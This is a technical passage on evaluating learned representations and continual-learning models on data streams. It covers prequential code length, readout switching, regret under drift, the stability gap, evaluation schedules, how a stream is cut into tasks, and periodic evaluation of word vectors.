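This total is called a code length because it is the length of a message that transmits the labels. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) describes a sender who transmits the labels to a receiver who already has the inputs and an identical copy of the untrained model. A label to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label with probability one half takes one bit. The receiver decodes each label and trains on it exactly as the sender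 does, which keeps the two copies identical. At the end the receiver has both the labels and the trained model, although the sender never transmitted the model's weights.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) used this code with neural networks to compress the labels of the MNIST digits to 4.10 kilobits. Without a model, the 60,000 labels take $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits each, or about 199 kilobits in total.

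Suppose two encoders each have a readout, A and B, and the two readouts give the correct labels of the same four examples these probabilities:

| Example | Readout A | Bits | Readout B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .5 | 1.00 | .5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | .7 | 0.51 | .5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | .8 | 0.32 | .6 | 0.74 |
| 4 | .9 | 0.15 | .9 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 1.99 | | 2.89 |

Both readouts end at .9, so a test after the fourth example would call the encoders equal. The code for A is 0.9 bits shorter because its readout got there sooner. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

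The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A label given probability .01 adds 6.6 bits to the loss, and one given probability 0 makes the loss infinite. Grünwald and de Rooij's *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* shows how easily this happens. A model that estimates probabilities by counting gives 1 a probability of 0 if the first outcome was 0. The paper fixes this by starting the count with an invented outcome. On a stream, the problem returns whenever a new class appears, so the readout should always reserve some probability for classes that haven't appeared yet.

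### The area under the loss curve

Let $\ell(n)$ be the average loss, on a new example, of a readout that has trained on $n$ examples. When the readout predicts example $t$, it has trained on $t-1$ others, so if the data do not drift, the expected cost of that label is $\ell(t-1)$. Adding up the costs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\ell(n)$$

which is the area under the curve of loss against training examples, drawn in steps one example wide. A representation from which a few examples suffice has a curve that drops early, and so a small area. One can also split the area at the height of the final loss:

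$$\mathbb{E}[L]=N\,\ell(N)+\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\big(\ell(n)-\ell(N)\big)$$

The first part is what the trained readout still can't predict, and the second is the extra bits used while it was learning. If both readouts in the example end up giving the correct label a probability of 0.9, the first part is $4\times0.152\approx0.61$ bits for each, and the second is 1.38 bits for A and 2.28 for B. Donoway and colleagues call the second part excess description length and compute it using the final model's loss on held-out data. The excess helps in interpreting a long code. If the labels are coin flips, the code takes one bit per label but the excess is near zero, because there was nothing to learn.

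Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, show that a test at the end of training can miss differences in how quickly networks learn. They overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and always used the red digit as the label. One network saw only the red channel, another saw red and green, and a third saw all three. After training on 100,000 images, results on held-out data did not clearly favor any of them. But the code for the red-only network was about 300 nats shorter, and most of that difference arose in the first 2,000 images, while the other two networks were learning to ignore the extra digits.

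Because the area grows with $N$, the ranking can depend on where the evaluator stops. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, compared representations of MNIST digits. With 60 labels, the code length was 94 nats for vectors from an autoencoder trained on the digits and 123 for vectors from a network trained on photographs. With about 32,000 labels the order reversed, with 4,898 nats for the autoencoder and 2,165 for the photograph network. They propose fixing a target loss $\varepsilon$ and counting only the area above it, $\sum_n\max(0,\ell(n)-\varepsilon)$, which stops growing once the readout reaches the target. In a test on three layers of a language model with a target loss of 0.1, this area was 2,765 nats for the middle layer and 7,070 for the top layer. The bottom layer did not reach the target within 474,838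 examples, so the paper could report only a lower bound of 40,883 nats.

On a drifting stream, the sum is still the area under the next-step loss curve, but that loss depends on when each example arrived as well as on how many came before it. Whitney and colleagues assume that more data never makes the readout worse, which can fail under drift, so their sum may never stop growing. An evaluator could instead report the sum for each period, as the loss accumulated while the readout gets back to the target after each change. Excess description length also assumes a fixed distribution, and it can be negative if the last stretch of the stream is harder than the rest.

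When labels come in runs, code length has the same weakness as online accuracy, because a rule that ignores the representation can score well. With 100 classes in runs of ten, a rule that gives 90% of the probability to the last label and splits the rest evenly among the other classes needs about 1.1 bits per label, against 6.6 for a uniform guess. The evaluator should therefore also compute the code length of such a rule. Holding back the latest $S$ labels from training, as in near-future accuracy, still gives a valid code, though a longer one.

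### Computing it

Training a new readout to convergence before every example would be far too slow. The common shortcut is to train a readout on all the data up to a split point, use it to encode the next block, add that block to the training data and repeat. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses this method for probes. The readout doesn't change within a block, so on a stream, the code length for a long block also includes the increase caused by the readout going out of date.

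Bornschein and colleagues instead train continuously, on each new mini-batch together with replayed earlier ones. This gave shorter codes than training in blocks over a wide range of computing budgets. Their code length on CIFAR-10 was 22,100 nats, compared with Blier and Ollivier's 31,400, though other improvements to training contributed to the difference. They also use each new mini-batch, after scoring it and before training on it, to adjust one number that controls how confident the model's predictions are.

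The code length depends on how the readout replays old data, and the best way to replay it depends on drift. On shuffled datasets, Bornschein and colleagues got the shortest codes by replaying all earlier examples almost equally often. On CLOC, the stream of geotagged photographs, strongly favouring recent examples worked much better. A code length therefore depends on both the encoder and the learning procedure, so two encoders are comparable only under the same procedure.

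### Switching between readouts

No single readout is best at every point. A linear one learns quickly but may level off early, while a deeper one needs more examples but reaches a lower loss. In *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) train $K$ readouts in parallel on the same vectors and combine their predictions with weights updated by a rule called fixed share. They assume that before each example, the best readout stays the same with probability $1-\alpha_t$ and is otherwise drawn at random from all $K$. They set $\alpha_t=(m-1)/t$, where $m$ is roughly how many stretches with different best readouts the evaluator expects.

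The algorithm keeps one number $s_k$ per readout, the logarithm of the joint probability of all the labels so far and of readout $k$ being the best one now:

1. Initialise the $K$ readouts, set every $s_k$ to $\ln(1/K)$, and open an empty list $Q$.
2. For each example $t$ in order, carry out steps 3 to 7.
3. Share the weight: $s_k\leftarrow\ln\big[(1-\alpha_t)e^{s_k}+\frac{\alpha_t}{K}\sum_j e^{s_j}\big]$.
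4. Store the current weights $e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ in $Q$.
5. Compute each readout's loss on the new label, $\ell_k=-\ln p_k(y_t\mid g(x_t))$.
6. Subtract it: $s_k\leftarrow s_k-\ell_k$. Readouts that predicted well gain weight.
7. Train every readout on the new example and on replayed earlier ones.
8. After the last example, return the code length $-\ln\sum_k e^{s_k}$ and the list $Q$.

Step 3 keeps every readout's weight above zero, so one that starts badly can still end up with the most weight. The list $Q$ records which readout was best at each point. Since the readouts don't affect one another, the evaluator can train them separately, save their losses and compute the weights afterwards. Trying other values of $m$ then takes little extra compute.

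Suppose a linear readout gives every correct label a probability of .7, and a deep one gives .5 for the first 500 labels and .9 for the next 500. Alone, they need 515 and 576 bits to encode the labels. Using the linear one for the first half and the deep one for the second would take 333 bits, but nobody knows the switching point beforehand. With $m=2$, not knowing it adds at most 16 bits, so the switched code is at most about 349 bits long. A fixed prior over the two readouts, without the sharing step, would take about 515 bits.

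### Rankings that depend on the readout

Li and colleagues tested six pre-trained image encoders on the 19 classification tasks of a benchmark called VTAB. They ranked the encoders on each task and averaged the ranks, so lower is better. The first column of figures uses the switched code length. The other two use ordinary test accuracy, with a linear readout and with the best of several deeper ones. The position among the six is in brackets:

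| Encoder and training method | Code length | Linear accuracy | Deeper readouts, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, DINO | 1.89 (1) | 2.26 (1) | 1.84 (1) |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 2.53 (2) | 2.37 (2) | 2.63 (2) |
| ViT-B, masked autoencoder | 3.79 (3) | 3.84 (4) | 3.24 (3) |
| ViT-B, supervised | 4.16 (4) | 4.18 (5) | 4.21 (4) |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 4.21 (5) | 4.53 (6) | 4.63 (6) |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 4.42 (6) | 3.82 (3) | 4.45 (5) |

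The supervised ResNet ranks third with a linear readout and fifth with deeper ones. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy ranks encoders inconsistently when there are several readouts, and that using a single code length avoids having to choose a readout. The inconsistency is modest here, because every change of order in the table is between encoders whose average ranks differ by less than 1.89, the smallest difference that their test counts as reliable. The top two encoders are the same under all three measures.

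In a second comparison, of twelve encoders, a large masked autoencoder ranked first on accuracy with deeper readouts but third on code length, because code length includes the high losses of a deep readout early in training. Someone with plenty of labels might reasonably prefer the accuracy ranking.

### The regret bound and drift

The regret of switching between readouts is the number of extra bits compared with the best sequence of readouts, each with the weights that fit all the data best in hindsight. Li and colleagues prove that this regret grows, on average, no faster than the logarithm of the number of examples, so the regret per example shrinks towards zero. Part of the regret comes from not knowing when to switch, and the rest comes from learning the weights. After $t$ examples the weights are still slightly wrong, which adds a loss proportional to $1/t$, and the sum of these losses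 over the stream grows logarithmically. For a well-specified readout with 1,000 weights, learning the weights adds about 10,000 bits over a million labels, or 0.01 bits per label.

The proof assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, that the readouts belong to the exponential family (a class of simple statistical models), and that their weights are fitted by maximum likelihood. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks trained by gradient descent don't meet the last two conditions, but argue that the code still works for choosing models as long as training converges to the best solution. For their main experiments, they reshuffled the benchmark's data to make the first condition hold. A drifting stream violates that condition, and there may then be no single solution for training to converge to.

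Suppose a readout only estimates what share of articles is relevant, and the share is 90% for 1,000 articles and then 10% for the next 1,000. A readout that counts everything so far uses about 1.53 bits per label in the second half, whereas one that knew the new share would use 0.47. The difference, or regret, is about 1,060 bits over the second half, compared with about 6 extra bits to learn the share if it had not changed. With the change, regret grows in proportion to the length of the stream, so making both halves ten times longer makes it ten times larger.

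Switching doesn't remove this cost if all the readouts learn from the whole past. Some readouts need to forget, for example by replaying mostly recent data or restarting occasionally, so that the weights can move to them after a change. The falling switching rate is less of a problem. Even after a million examples, with two readouts and $m=2$, a readout that gives each correct label probability .9 needs only about 58 labels to overtake one that gives it .7.

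Even good forgetting has a price. Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama (2025), in *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses*, compare a learner with a sequence of best weights that moves over time, and let $P_T$ be the total distance those weights travel in $T$ steps. For losses that include the logistic loss, their bound on the regret is of order

$$d\log T\,\big(1+T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. Apart from the logarithm, a stream eight times as long with the same total drift doubles the drift term. If the weights keep moving at a steady pace, $P_T$ grows with $T$ and so does the regret per stream, in full proportion. If the changes are few and sudden, the regret is much smaller. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) gives a bound of order $m\log(T/m)$ for $m$ stable stretches.

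The code length remains well defined under drift, but it is no longer guaranteed to be close to the best achievable. A difference in code length between two encoders may therefore partly reflect how well the readouts adapt to the drift.

### When the encoder also moves

The discussion so far assumes a fixed encoder, whose stored vectors the evaluator can replay with little compute. When the encoder is also learning, those vectors go out of date, so replaying ten old examples for each new one means running the encoder eleven times instead of once. If the evaluator replays the stored vectors anyway, the readout learns from vectors produced by different versions of the encoder, which lengthens the code for reasons unrelated to how much the encoder has learned.

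The total also mixes the encoder's progress with the readout's. Titsias, Galashov and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data*, provide figures that show the mixing, though in online accuracy rather than bits. They presented CIFAR-100 as ten successive groups of ten classes and used a linear readout that can discount what it learned earlier. One version never discounts, and the other learns from the stream how much to discount. These are online accuracies in per cent:

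| Readout | Random encoder, fixed | Encoder learning from the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Never discounts the past | 12.1 | 44.5 |
| Learns how much to discount | 32.7 | 51.2 |

Replacing the first readout with a better one adds 20.6 points with the fixed random encoder, even though the representation is unchanged. Letting the encoder learn while keeping the first readout adds 32.4 points. Making both changes adds 39.1 points, much less than the sum of the separate gains, so there is no unique way to divide the improvement between them. On the same data in shuffled order, the two readouts differed by only half a point with either encoder, which suggests that the 20.6-point gap comes from drift.

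An evaluator can separate the two by computing the code on frozen checkpoints:

1. Choose a labelled sequence that the encoder has not trained on, and fix its length and order.
2. At each checkpoint, freeze a copy of the encoder and encode the whole sequence once.
3. Start the same set of readouts from the same initial weights, and compute the switched code length.
4. Do the same for the encoder as it was before the stream began, and report how many bits per label the later checkpoints save.

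The live code, by contrast, is the running total on the stream itself, with one set of readouts that never restarts. Its length per label can fall or rise while the frozen code stays the same. Suppose the encoder stops learning on the first day and its readout improves as readout A did. The live code falls from 1 bit per label to 0.15, which looks like progress, but the frozen code is 1.99 bits at every checkpoint. Now suppose an update swaps two numbers in every vector. A readout that gave correct labels a probability of .9 may now give them .1, which raises the live code to 3.3 bits per label until the readout relearns. The frozen code does not change, because its readouts start afresh at each checkpoint.

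| | Live code | Code on frozen checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| What changes during the sequence | Encoder and readouts | Readouts only |
| Labels | Those of the stream, in their only order | The same chosen sequence each time |
| Old examples | Need encoding again after updates | Need encoding once per checkpoint |
| What a shorter code means | The whole system predicts better | A new readout learns faster from the vectors |

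The live code is the right score for a system that will run with its readout attached, but the frozen code is better for comparing encoders. Li and colleagues came close to comparing the two on shuffled data. They encoded ImageNet's labels once with a frozen pre-trained encoder and once with the same encoder learning from the labels as they arrived. The learning encoder showed a benefit only after about 800,000 examples. On medical images unlike the encoder's pre-training data, a network trained from scratch overtook a linear readout on the frozen encoder after 150,000 examples. In both cases the labels trained the encoder, so the live code included supervised learning that an encoder trained without labels wouldn't get.

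Continuous training can also lengthen the live code. Bornschein and colleagues found that networks updated throughout a sequence often end up slightly worse than networks trained from scratch on all of it. On CIFAR-100, one network had a test error of 32.0% after continuous training and 28.1% after ordinary training. Part of a gap between a live code and a frozen one may therefore come from the optimiser.

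Both kinds of code need error bars. On shuffled data, an evaluator can reorder the examples and repeat the run. Li and colleagues did this five times for one encoder on CIFAR-100 and got a code length of 55,906 nats with a standard deviation of 134, while the nearest competitors' code lengths differed by almost 5,000 nats. Shuffling a drifting stream would remove the drift, so the evaluator can instead take the difference between two encoders' code lengths on each label and apply the block method described for online accuracy.

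## Deciding when and how often to evaluate

To refit a readout or compute a code on frozen checkpoints, an evaluator has to decide which checkpoints to save. A stream has no natural end, so a single final score depends on where the experimenter stopped. For example, in the invented accuracy matrix used earlier, model A led model B by 7 points on period 2 data at the end of period 2 but trailed by 7 points one period later.

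The result also depends on which data came last in the stream. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, trained a network on five pairs of handwritten digits in sequence, with no protection against forgetting. Its final accuracy averaged 19.5% over the five pairs, about what a network would get by classifying the newest pair correctly and the other four incorrectly. Testing it only on the newest pair would have given a very high score.

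Testing only at the end also rewards methods that are useless before then, such as storing examples as they arrive and training a network from scratch just before the test. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022) therefore counts the computation for this retraining every time the evaluator queries the model.

### Evaluation schedules and their cost

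The evaluation period is the number of training examples or updates between consecutive evaluations. An evaluator can test after every update, at longer fixed intervals, at known change points, or once at the end.

To compare the costs, suppose a stream has 20 blocks of 200 updates, each update uses 256 images, and the evaluator tests on 500 images from every block so far. These are roughly the sizes in one of De Lange and colleagues' experiments. Training on an image takes about three times as much computation as testing on it, because the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. With $m$ test images per block, $k$ blocks so far, $B$ images per update and $\rho$ updates between evaluations,

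$$\frac{\text{evaluation cost}}{\text{training cost}}\approx\frac{mk}{3B\rho}$$

The table gives this ratio for the whole stream. The last column also includes encoding 2,500 labelled images per block to fit a new readout at each evaluation, but not fitting the readout itself.

| Schedule | Evaluations | Cost relative to training, existing readout | Cost relative to training, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
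| After every update | 4,000 | 6.8 | 41 |
| Every 10 updates | 400 | 0.68 | 4.1 |
| Every 100 updates | 40 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| At each change point | 20 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Once, at the end | 1 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

Testing after every update is practical in a small experiment, but refitting a readout that often usually isn't. This is probably why researchers tend to refit only when a block ends, as Lanzillotta and colleagues did.

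An evaluator can save time by testing a saved copy of the model on a second machine while training continues. The evaluation period is then the time one evaluation takes. Using fewer test images also saves time, but using too few can distort the result. On the digit pairs, De Lange and colleagues measured a lowest accuracy on old data of 72.3% with the full test set, 73.0% with 1,000 test images per pair, and 69.4% with 100.

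Small test sets push the minimum down because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually an underestimate. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 90% and an evaluator tests it 100 times, each time on a fresh sample of 100 images. Each score has a standard error of 3 points, and the lowest of 100 scores falls about 2.5 standard errors below the mean, so the minimum will be around 82.5%. With 1,000 images per test, it will be around 87.6%.

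### The stability gap

De Lange and colleagues tested networks after every update and found that accuracy on old data often collapses just after the stream changes and then partly recovers. They call this the stability gap. Evaluators had largely missed it because they tested only at the end of each task (a block of the stream with its own distribution), when much of the accuracy had returned.

They proposed three measures of the worst performance. Let $A(E_i,f_n)$ be the accuracy of the model after update $n$ on held-out data from task $i$, and let $t_i$ be the last update of task $i$. Minimum accuracy takes the lowest score on each old task since the model learned it, and averages over the old tasks:

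$$\text{min-ACC}_k=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ \min_{t_i<n\le t}A(E_i,f_n)$$

Worst-case accuracy combines this with the score on the current task $k$:

$$\text{WC-ACC}_t=\frac{1}{k}A(E_k,f_t)+\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)\text{min-ACC}_k$$

Windowed forgetting is the largest fall within any $w$ consecutive evaluations, averaged over all $N$ test sets:

$$\text{WF}^w_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{n\le t}\ \max_{n-w<m<m'\le n}\big(A(E_i,f_m)-A(E_i,f_{m'})\big)$$

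Suppose a model's accuracy on one old task is 90, 60, 40, 70 and 85 at five successive evaluations, and it ends with 88 on the new task. Average accuracy at the end is 86.5, but minimum accuracy is 40 and worst-case accuracy is 64. For the old task, windowed forgetting is 30 with $w=2$ and 50 with $w=3$. Windowed forgetting suits streams without clear task boundaries because the evaluator doesn't need to know when tasks begin and end.

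One of De Lange and colleagues' experiments used Split-MiniImagenet, which presents 100 classes of photographs in 20 groups of five. The network also trained on a store of up to 10,000 old images. Average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. The worst-case measures, in per cent, depended on the evaluation period:

| Updates between evaluations | Minimum accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Windowed forgetting, $w=10$ | Windowed forgetting, $w=100$ |
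|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 60.9 | 63.0 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 57.7 | 59.3 |

Most of the gap between 32.9% and 0.5% comes from the choice of measure, since even the sparsest schedule gives a minimum of 3.6%. The schedule mattered more on the digit pairs, where minimum accuracy was 73.0% with a test after every update and 91.3% with a test every 100 updates. In two of five runs on a set of small photographs, testing every 100 updates completely missed a fall to zero accuracy on one task.

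The window in windowed forgetting is a fixed number of evaluations, so it covers more updates when evaluations are less frequent. Ten evaluations cover 10 updates in the first row of the table and about 100 in the second, which probably explains why windowed forgetting rises from 56.6 to 60.9. Values from papers with different evaluation schedules are comparable only if their windows cover the same number of updates.

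De Lange and colleagues' explanation is that a network has usually fitted its old data well by the time a new task begins, so the gradient from replayed old examples is close to zero and the first updates depend almost entirely on the new data. These updates damage performance on the old data, so the old examples' gradient grows again and the network relearns them.

The gap also occurs when the network sees each example only once. In that setting, accuracy on the digit pairs fell by an average of nearly 40 points within ten updates, although the usual forgetting score was only 5. On the small photographs, the network's accuracy dropped to zero at least once on every earlier task, but its final average accuracy was 41.8%.

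### Replaying everything does not remove the gap

The gap persists even when the model can train on all its old data. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, trained a network on five image tasks in order, using all the data so far each time, and accuracy on the first task still fell sharply whenever a new task began. They attribute this to the path the weights take during training. The old and new solutions are probably connected by a path along which performance on old data stays good, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't follow it.

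Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) show in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* that a final score may be a poor measure of how far accuracy drops during training. With full replay on the digit pairs, the widely used optimiser Adam ended at 99.1% accuracy and their method at 99.0%, but the average minimum accuracy was 71.0% for Adam and 97.6% for their method.

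The same drop and recovery occurs when software agents learn by trial and error. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained agents to balance a pole and changed how the observations were encoded from task to task. Although the agents could practise all earlier tasks throughout, performance on an old task fell sharply after at least one change with each of four learning algorithms, then recovered partly or fully.

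A dip in accuracy doesn't prove that the data have drifted. In *Chunking* (2023), the data arrived in chunks from a single distribution, yet accuracy on held-out data dropped suddenly at the start of new chunks in all but one of the plots.

The size of the gap depends on how the data changes. De Lange and colleagues rotated the digits by a fixed angle from one task to the next. Raising that angle from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points and minimum accuracy by 25.1, from 94.3% to 69.2%. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a much smaller drop when training moved gradually from the old objective to the new one. Benchmarks with abrupt switches may therefore overstate the gap for streams that drift slowly.

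### Is the gap in the encoder or the readout?

The experiments above scored the whole network, so the output layer might have failed during the dip while the encoder kept its information. Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, compared the network's linear output layer with a classifier that used the same encoder but assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean vector, computed from all the training images so far. They measured the largest fall in accuracy on an old task as a share of the accuracy on that task before the new one began.

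| Benchmark | Fall with linear output layer (%) | Fall with nearest class mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 in 5 tasks | 54.0 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-100 in 10 tasks | 63.0 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet subset in 5 tasks | 61.6 | 28.8 |
| ImageNet subset in 10 tasks | 49.2 | 12.1 |

Łapacz and colleagues conclude that the output layer causes most of the gap. The encoder didn't necessarily cause the remaining fall, because each task added classes, and choosing among more classes is harder even with unchanged vectors. The researchers tested once per pass through the data, so in the five-task CIFAR-100 experiment the first test came after at least 78 updates and could have missed the lowest accuracy. With full replay, the nearest-mean readout was only slightly more stable than the output layer, so their conclusion may apply mainly to networks that keep few old examples.

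Later work supports a difference between readouts but doesn't settle the question. Lanzillotta and colleagues tracked the average vector of each old class in a network trained without replay. Soon after a switch, these averages lost almost all of their component in the directions that separate the current classes. So the vectors move quickly, although some information about the old classes survives in other directions. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that backward transfer was close to zero for every model and method when measured with a refitted probe. The paper attributes this to retraining the probe at each evaluation.

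None of these experiments refitted a readout during the first few updates after a change. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that most brief dips are in the readout, but those results come from a different kind of training. An evaluator can check this by saving checkpoints 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 updates after each change and later refitting a readout to each. In the earlier example, this would take about 1.6 times as much computation as training, compared with 41 times for refitting after every update.

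Pusch and colleagues used a similar idea without refitting, testing every 15 steps during the first 30,000 steps of each task and every 250 steps after that. On a live stream, nobody knows the change points beforehand, and a drift alarm goes off only after the change, so the evaluator can keep the most recent checkpoints and delete them if no alarm comes. In Gama and colleagues' test with a fading factor of 0.997, the longest average delay before an alarm was 3,632 examples. With that delay and batches of 128, the evaluator needs the latest 29 checkpoints.

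### Turning a curve into one number

Frequent evaluation produces a curve, and people who want to compare models usually summarise it with its final value, its mean or its lowest value. The mean over the stream is known as average anytime accuracy, or area under the curve. If $k_j$ is the number of tasks that have begun by evaluation $j$, then after $t$ evaluations it is

$$\text{AAA}_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\frac{1}{k_j}\sum_{i=1}^{k_j}A(E_i,f_j)$$

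*Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) tests every 1,000 training samples and reports the area under the accuracy curve alongside the final accuracy.

Carreira and colleagues computed the cumulative score for their video streams by interpolating the results to 10,000 evenly spaced points, or one every 8.6 seconds for a 24-hour stream, and averaging them. This average counts early improvement and is less sensitive to stretches of video that are harder than others. Even spacing also matters when the evaluator tests more often after a change, because a plain mean of the results would give the periods after changes too much weight.

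Here are two invented models with their accuracy on earlier data, in per cent, at different times after a change:

| Updates since the change | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 91 |
| Model D | 75 | 75 | 76 | 78 | 80 | 82 |

The winner depends on the summary:

| Summary | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Final value | 91 | 82 |
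| Plain mean of the six evaluations | 65.2 | 77.7 |
| Mean over evenly spaced, interpolated points | 85.5 | 79.8 |
| Lowest value | 30 | 75 |

Model C is better for most of the 1,000 updates, and the interpolated mean reflects this. The plain mean favours model D because four of the six evaluations took place in the first 100 updates. Interpolation doesn't make up for a schedule that is too sparse, because it can't recover a dip that falls between two evaluations.

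Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, found similar disagreements between real methods. All four methods below learned CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks with 2,000 stored images. The evaluators fitted the probe at the end of the stream. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Final | Mean over the stream | Worst case | Refitted probe |
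|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER, plain replay | 28.2 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 44.9 |
| ER + LwF, replay that also imitates the earlier model | 30.4 | 39.2 | 15.3 | 44.4 |
| MIR, replay of the examples most at risk | 29.4 | 33.1 | 11.6 | 43.4 |
| SCR, contrastive training with a nearest-mean readout | 28.3 | 42.1 | 20.3 | 37.0 |

The final scores are within about 2 points of one another, and the spread between runs was often about as large. SCR has the best mean and worst case by a clear margin but the lowest probe accuracy. It is a reasonable choice for a team that runs the encoder and readout together as the stream arrives, but one of the other three is better if the team wants the encoder for other tasks. On a second benchmark, with 200 classes, SCR was behind the other three on all four measures, so its stability on CIFAR-100 isn't a general property of the method.

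The means in the table are higher than the final scores partly because the model had fewer classes to choose from early on. This is another reason to compare such means only between models on the same stream.

If users depend on the system all the time, the mean and lowest scores over the stream matter most. If the team releases a checkpoint every month, the scores at each release matter, and a dip that ends before the release doesn't affect users. Publishing the curve is best in either case, because readers can compute any of these summaries from it.

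### Cutting a continuous stream into tasks

Most of these measures need a stream divided into tasks or periods, so the evaluator has to divide a continuous stream. How the evaluator divides it affects the scores even if the model stays the same. Suppose that after 12 weeks a model scores 90% on this week's data and 2 points less for each week of age. With one-week periods, it scores 90% on the current period and an average of 78% on past ones. With four-week periods, the same model scores 87% and 75%.

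Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested how much this matters when the training also follows the tasks. Their stream was 40 weeks of network traffic from a Czech internet provider, and the model had to predict the average duration of connections in the next ten minutes. They cut it into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and kept the stream, the model and the training budget the same. The four methods were fine-tuning, replay, and two that limit changes to the model, EWC (elastic weight consolidation) and LwF (learning without forgetting). The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, and the forgetting score. Lower is better for both:

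| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

The errors for 44-day tasks are two and a half to three times those for 30-day tasks. Of the methods compared, EWC has the highest error on 9-day tasks and the lowest on 44-day tasks. Replay appears to help old tasks when the data is divided into 9-day tasks (backward transfer of 1.67) and harm them when it is divided into 44-day tasks (−1.95).

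Part of the change in error may come from the test setup. Filat and colleagues divided the prediction target by the largest value in each task's training data, so the scale of the errors changes with the cut, and each cut also has its own test data. Comparing methods within one cut avoids this problem. The differences between methods are small for 9 and 30 days, and Filat and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between repeated runs, so some of the changes in ranking could be noise. The gap between fine-tuning and EWC at 44 days is less likely to be noise.

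Filat and colleagues also propose a check that needs no training. It moves each boundary by up to a day and measures how much the differences between the tasks' data distributions change. The average change was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks, so the shortest tasks were the most sensitive to where the boundaries fell. The check doesn't predict how well models will do, since the 44-day tasks had the most stable boundaries and by far the largest errors.

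Conclusions can also hold when task length changes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared evolutionary methods with standard reinforcement learning on tasks of 50, 200 and 400 generations, keeping the total at 4,000 generations. Longer tasks caused more forgetting, but at every length there was at least one evolutionary method that no reinforcement learning method matched on both learning and retention.

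An evaluator can find out which situation applies by repeating the comparison with two or three period lengths and with the boundaries shifted by a few days. If the model trains continuously on the stream and the periods are used only for scoring, this requires regrouping each checkpoint's test results but no new training.

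## Keeping test sets valid while the data change

Frequent tests are useful only while their stored answers are correct, and drift can make those answers wrong, as in the earlier example of chest X-rays labelled before 2020. Word vectors are a good case to study because their standard tests rely on human judgments about words. Researchers usually collect these judgments once and reuse them for years, while some of the words take on new meanings.

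### Periodic evaluation in RiverText

RiverText, the library for training word vectors on streams, tests the vectors while it trains them. Iturra-Bocaz and Bravo-Marquez call the procedure periodic evaluation. It needs a stream of tweets, a model, a test set and an evaluation period $p$:

1. Train the model on the next $p$ tweets.
2. Pass the current vocabulary, its vectors and the test set to an evaluator function, and save the single number it returns.
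3. Go back to step 1 for as long as tweets arrive.

The tests compare the vectors directly, so there is no readout to fit. In a similarity test, people have rated how closely the two words in each pair are related. The evaluator computes the cosine of each pair's vectors, ranks the pairs once by cosine and once by human rating, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

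Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

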